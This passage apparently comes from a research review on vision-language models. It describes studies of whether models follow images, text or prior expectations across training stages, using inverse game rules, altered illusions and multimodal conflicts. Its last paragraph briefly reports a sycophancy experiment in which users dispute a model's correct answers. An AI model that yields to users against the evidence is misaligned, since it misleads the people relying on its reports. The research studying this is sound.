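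Fine-tuning can also strengthen an expectation. Alam showed models finished game boards and asked who had won, either under the standard rules or under inverse rules that make the usual winner the loser. The boards were the same under both sets of rules. Training on one set, whether by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, improved the models' answers under those rules but made their answers under the opposite rules worse than before. Training on both sets improved results on games that the models hadn't trained on.

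Vankadaru and DuTell checked several training stages of the same models, including four stages of InternVL3.5-8B and the versions of MiMo-VL-7B after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. At every stage, the models were more likely to follow the image over their expectation when the image was clearer, and less likely when the expectation was stronger. The size of these effects could still have differed between stages.

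### Illusions and contradictory text

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because of the circles around them. A VLM could answer correctly by recalling that they are equal, so Vo and colleagues added versions of six illusions in which the usual answer is wrong, for instance because the circles really do differ. The five models they tested answered 51% of all the questions correctly but only 24% of those about altered versions, which implies about 78% on the originals. The models may have recalled the usual answer, but they may also have failed to notice small differences, since either would lead them to call the circles equal. This study, too, tested finished models, so its results don't show what instruction tuning or DPO contributed.

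Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, tested what ten models do when text, a picture and a sound each suggest a different answer. Eight chose the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 72% of cases and followed the text in 7%. When only text and a picture conflicted, all ten favoured the picture. Earlier studies found that VLMs favour text, but they used different models and tests, so the difference can't be attributed to any training method. A model that follows a picture over a written statement could also still trust its own expectations over the picture and, for example, miscount a dog's legs.

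The sycophancy experiment described earlier comes closer to testing whether a model follows text over the image before and after DPO, because the user disputes what the model has correctly reported from the image. After DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B nearly always kept its first answer, whether or not the image supported it.
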